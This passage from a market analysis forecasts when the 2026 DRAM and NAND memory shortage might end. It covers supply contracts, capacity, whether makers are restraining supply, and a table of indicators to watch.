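Long contracts should slow a fall in memory prices. SK hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung and Micron have made similar commitments. These contracts protect memory makers best in a mild downturn. In a severe one, customers with too much memory would have strong reasons to renegotiate, and makers would still have to sell their uncommitted output at whatever price buyers would pay.

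Profits are also far higher than in any earlier boom. TechInsights expects the three large makers to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, roughly 65% more than in the whole previous decade, and $1.3 trillion from 2026 to 2028. About $1 trillion of that would come in 2027 and 2028, so the forecast assumes no crash before 2029 and can't serve as evidence that none will occur. High profits also give every maker the money to build more factories.

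Demand may be broader than it was in 2018, because AI agents also need CPUs with their own memory. In May, TrendForce noted that AI servers were moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four or fewer GPUs. But the same cloud companies buy both, so they could cut spending on both at once.

### The case for a glut by 2028

Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) reports that by July 2026 investors were asking whether record spending on data centres would end in oversupply. Thomas Howell also raises the risk of overcapacity in CSIS's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026). GF Securities is more definite, with prices falling by half in 2028 in its main scenario and by up to 75% in its most extreme one. A halving looks moderate compared with the falls of about two-thirds in the last two cycles.

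Kye, a former Samsung executive, bases a similar warning on Chinese expansion and the possibility that AI spending won't earn enough to continue after 2028. Outlook Respawn reports that Kye cited an estimate of world memory capacity of 6 million wafers a month in the second half of 2027. That number is very hard to believe as a forecast of DRAM supply, since the higher of the two earlier estimates puts world DRAM output at 2.25 million. Flash memory may account for part of the difference, but the three large makers' main projects add only about a million wafers in all of 2027. The concern about AI returns doesn't depend on the 6 million figure and is much more plausible.

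Flash memory is the best current example of how quickly a shortage can end. Micron's NAND prices rose about 30% in the quarter to early September 2026. TrendForce expects the industry's contract prices to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter, then stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027. As recently as July, TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) expected no downward pressure on NAND prices until the second half of 2027.

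IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects a surplus of NAND in 2027 but a continuing shortage of DRAM, for two reasons. Makers may raise the supply of NAND bits by 25–30% that year, considerably more than the likely increase in DRAM. Chinese cloud companies have also cut their orders for data-centre drives, and new orders from North America have not filled the gap.

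On this evidence, ordinary DRAM prices will most likely start to fall between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. They would fall sooner only if buyers cut server orders sharply, because too little new capacity can open in time. The fall would come later only if AI demand kept growing at about 30% a year after becoming the largest part of the market.

### Whether makers are holding back

IDC doubts that chipmakers are expanding as fast as they can. It names "deliberate supply discipline" as a secondary cause of the shortage, after AI demand. CSIS adds in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that the companies' public positions appear uniform.

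SK hynix's accounts give this view some support. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the 40 trillion won minimum it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from gains on its stake in the flash maker Kioxia.

The limit for 2027 is cleanroom space. TrendForce, which owns no factories, agreed in its March bulletin. But space is short partly because manufacturers were cautious earlier, as when Samsung stopped work on its P5 fab, so the shortage reflects both a physical limit and the manufacturers' own decisions.

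Each maker would gain by expanding while the others hold back. Suppose three equal makers supply the market, and every 1% of extra supply lowers the price by 2% (an illustrative value). If one maker raises output by 9%, total supply rises 3% and the price falls 6%. That maker's revenue rises 2.5%, while each rival's revenue falls 6%. If all three raise output by 9%, the price falls 18% and each maker's revenue falls 11%. So all three can hold back without any agreement, because each expects the others to expand if it does.

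Memory makers seem to be competing to expand at the moment rather than holding back supply to keep prices high. Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments, Micron is doubling its capital spending, and SK hynix has raised its own by a third. The best test will be how quickly they fill new cleanrooms with tools once the rooms are finished. If a maker installs tools as fast as suppliers can deliver them, it was short of space, but if it leaves the rooms half empty while prices are high, it is limiting supply to protect the price.

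### Signs to watch

| Sign | Latest reading | Favours an early end | Favours a late end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract prices of ordinary DRAM | forecast to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 | flat by the second quarter of 2027 | still rising more than 5% a quarter in late 2027 |
| Makers' inventories | "extremely tight" at Micron in September | rising for two quarters in a row | flat or falling |
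| Cancelled orders | other buyers took up much of the DRAM that Chinese cloud companies gave up | no one takes the released supply | new buyers take it at the same price |
| Server lead times | above 40 weeks at Hewlett Packard Enterprise | falling quickly | unchanged through 2027 |
| Tool deliveries | makers ordering early and installing faster | a jump in the first half of 2027 | delays, or finished cleanrooms standing empty |
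| Cleanroom dates | most recent changes brought dates forward | more dates move forward | dates slip into 2029 |
| Cloud companies' spending plans | up 50% in 2027 | flat or lower for 2028 | another large rise for 2028 |

Spot prices, which traders pay for immediate delivery, usually move one or two quarters before contract prices, according to FutureSearch. But a drop in spot prices can be misleading. In March 2026, DDR5 spot prices fell while contract prices held firm, and one economist suggested that a 16 GB module might return to a normal price by the end of the year. Contract prices rose in every quarter that followed. A fall in spot prices is stronger evidence that the shortage is easing if cloud companies are also cutting orders, because traders mostly serve smaller buyers.

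Whether inventories are rising or falling matters more than their level. Memory makers' stocks were still above normal when prices recovered in late 2023, so they may still look low when prices start to fall. Stocks at cloud companies would be more informative, but those companies rarely publish them. The closest substitute is an unexplained drop in memory purchases while server construction continues.

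Cancellations probably give the earliest warning of a fall in demand. If new supply were to end the shortage, the first sign would be a rise in tool deliveries, since makers need several months to produce finished memory with new tools. Contract prices confirm either change only after it has begun.

A fall in DDR5 prices would matter for accelerators even if HBM stayed scarce. Assuming TrendForce's 2027 HBM price of $3.70 per gigabit and a trade ratio of 3, an HBM wafer earns only about 60% as much as a DDR5 wafer when DDR5 is at GF Securities' peak of $16 per GB, or $2 per gigabit. If DDR5 fell to $8 per GB, an HBM wafer would earn about 20% more than a DDR5 wafer. Memory makers would then have a reason to move wafers back to HBM, so the supply of memory for AI chips could start growing faster at the same time as memory got cheaper for phone and PC makers.
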